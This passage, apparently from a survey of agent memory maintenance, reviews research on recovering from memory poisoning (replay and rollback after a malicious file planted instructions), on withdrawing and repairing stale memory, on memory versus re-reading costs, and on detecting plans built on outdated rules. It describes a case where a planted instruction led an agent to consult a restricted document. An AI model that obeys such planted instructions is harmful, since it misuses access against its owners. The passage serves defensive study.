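4. Repeat the call that wrote the summary, using the new note A and the old note B.
5. If the inputs to a call can't be cleaned, go back to a saved copy of the memory from before the blog post and repeat everything that came after it.

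The last step is necessary if, for example, the blog post led the assistant to open documents it would not otherwise have read, because leaving out the post wouldn't undo that choice.

Uyar tested the method on eight scripted chains of tasks in which a malicious file planted an instruction in memory. Deleting the affected records or resetting the memory stopped the attack, but the agent then answered none of the later questions that relied on harmless memories. Selective replay and a full rollback both stopped the attack and preserved 75% of those answers. Replay used 9 model calls after the discovery and rollback used 17. A run without recovery used 8, so the repair seems to have taken about one call with replay and nine with rollback.

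That saving applies to memories stored as separate records. When the agent kept one running summary, the algorithm always fell back to a full rollback, because nearly everything had passed through that summary.

In another test, with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, the agent had learned from a malicious file to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. Replay revoked four records and repeated two model calls. The agent then went back to using the public policy and still remembered a contractor's meal allowance. Replay succeeded in all six runs, three on this task and three on another, but Uyar had chosen the two tasks because they gave the strongest results.

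The algorithm depends on somebody having already identified the bad source. Identifying it can be the hardest part. In the case of the planted policy, one diagnostic method attributed the fault to the model every time. The algorithm also depends on the links being complete. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance.

Uyar's proof also assumes that repeating a call with the same inputs gives the same output. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems benefit from this property when they rebuild outdated files. A language model that rebuilds a record may word it differently or omit something, so someone should check the new record before the agent relies on it.

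### Withdrawing everything before repairing anything

An agent may act on an outdated summary while it is being repaired. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws every affected item immediately and makes a repaired version available only after it passes a check.

Not every item is worth repairing. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the system repairs item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ the item's value and $c_i$ the cost of repairing it. The system chooses the repairs that maximise

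$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. It must also repair anything that a chosen item depends on. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a note with a value of 1 and a cost of 5 contributes $-0.5$ and isn't worth repairing by itself. If a summary with a value of 4 and the same cost depends on it, the summary contributes 2.5, and repairing both gives 2.0.

Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available to agents after a source changed. MemoRepair left none, a result guaranteed by withdrawing every affected item when the dependency links are complete. It then attempted only selected repairs, which produced 91–94% as many successful repairs as attempting all of them, at 57–76% of the cost.

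However, most of the withdrawn memory was never restored. MemoRepair restored between 5.1% and 45.1% of the items it considered repairable, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change, and attempting every repair would have restored at most 48.8%. The rates were lowest after deletions, because many items can't be rebuilt once their source is gone.

### Repairing memory or reading the sources again

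Re-reading the current documents for each task avoids most of this work. In the hospital experiments described earlier, Chu also compared the cost of re-reading with that of keeping a memory, counting every token from the first reading to the last use. Over $k$ later uses, memory costs more than re-reading by

$$\Delta C(k) = \Delta I + \Delta U_0 + \Delta R + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(U_{\text{mem},j} - U_{\text{reread},j}\big).$$

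The first three terms are the extra tokens needed to build the memory, use it once before the change, and repair it. The sum compares the tokens needed for each later use with memory and without it. If the first three terms total 6,000 tokens and each later use saves 500, memory breaks even after 12 later uses. If each later use takes more tokens with memory, it never breaks even.

Repairing only the affected notes used a tenth to a fifth of the tokens that rebuilding the whole memory did, but the complete process still used 3.5–4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading in the main test. The records were short, and the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the originals. Each later use also used more tokens with memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model, record size and method.

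The result changed when Chu extended the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results and nursing charts that the task didn't need. Memory then became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of the saving came from lost content, because 225 of the 520 model calls that extracted facts from the added documents hit their output limit. Re-reading only the relevant documents was cheapest at every length, though the study's design made this likely.

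Neither approach was clearly more accurate. Answers from re-reading included the changed dose more often but left out more of the other medications. Re-reading got both right for 9 and 10 of 13 patients with the two models, compared with 8 and 7 for repaired memory, and neither difference was significant. No method listed a revoked document's drug in 288 uses. This is reassuring about the software but was expected, because every method had removed the document and its notes.

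Reading the release policy before every release would take the deployment assistant little work, since the policy is a sentence or two. But the company would have to keep an official current version somewhere. If the only sources are messages in the company's chat, the assistant will find both rules each time it re-reads them and will have to work out again which one applies.

### Plans made under an old rule

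An agent can have the current rule in its memory and still follow a plan made under the old one. Suppose that in February one agent wrote a release plan for a payment fix that required one approval, and another agent picks it up in June, when the rule requires more than one. The second agent retrieves the latest release plan and the latest rule, so both records look current. If it follows the plan, the fix goes out with only one approval.

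*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) distinguishes an up-to-date memory from an up-to-date plan. For each input $x$ that matters to an action, let $F(x)$ be the version the plan used, $C(x)$ the version the agent now holds and $H(x)$ the version its owner currently has. The memory is up to date if $C(x) = H(x)$ for every input, and the plan is up to date if $F(x) = H(x)$ for every input. In the example, $C$ and $H$ are both the March rule, but $F$ is the January rule. Refreshing the agent's memory can't correct this, because it changes $C$ but not $F$.

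PlanFence stores each plan with the exact versions of the records used to make it. Before an important action, it asks each record's owner for the current version. If any record has changed, PlanFence requests one new plan and checks again. If the new plan is also out of date, it blocks the action.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this stored information with S-Bus, existing software that checks whether the inputs an agent read have since changed. S-Bus normally records only what an agent read in its own session, so it detected none of 30 outdated plans that one agent had handed to another. When they also supplied the versions of the inputs each plan was based on, it detected all 30.

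A later test ran 30 tasks with five live agents and changed a requirement after the planning stage. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. A version that only refreshed the agent's memory acted on the old plan every time, but it could hardly have done better because it refreshed the memory after the agent had chosen its action. A fairer version refreshed the memory before the choice, and the agent chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks. None of the tasks succeeded, however, because a later checking agent still had the old requirement and reversed the correct action.

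PlanFence's checks added 143–237 milliseconds per action on a simulated mobile network, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds, and was faster only when there was no more than about one change per action. Rapid changes can also stop the work entirely. With a simulated two-second delay for replanning and two relevant changes per second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions.

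Chen and colleagues rely on the application to record each plan's inputs and declare which ones matter. If nobody lists the review rule as an input to the release plan, PlanFence won't detect that it changed. An up-to-date plan can also be wrong, as it was in 2 of 30 recorded decisions where no input had changed. The check and the release are separate steps, so the head of engineering could still change the rule between them. To prevent this, the release service itself would have to check the rule as part of carrying out the release.
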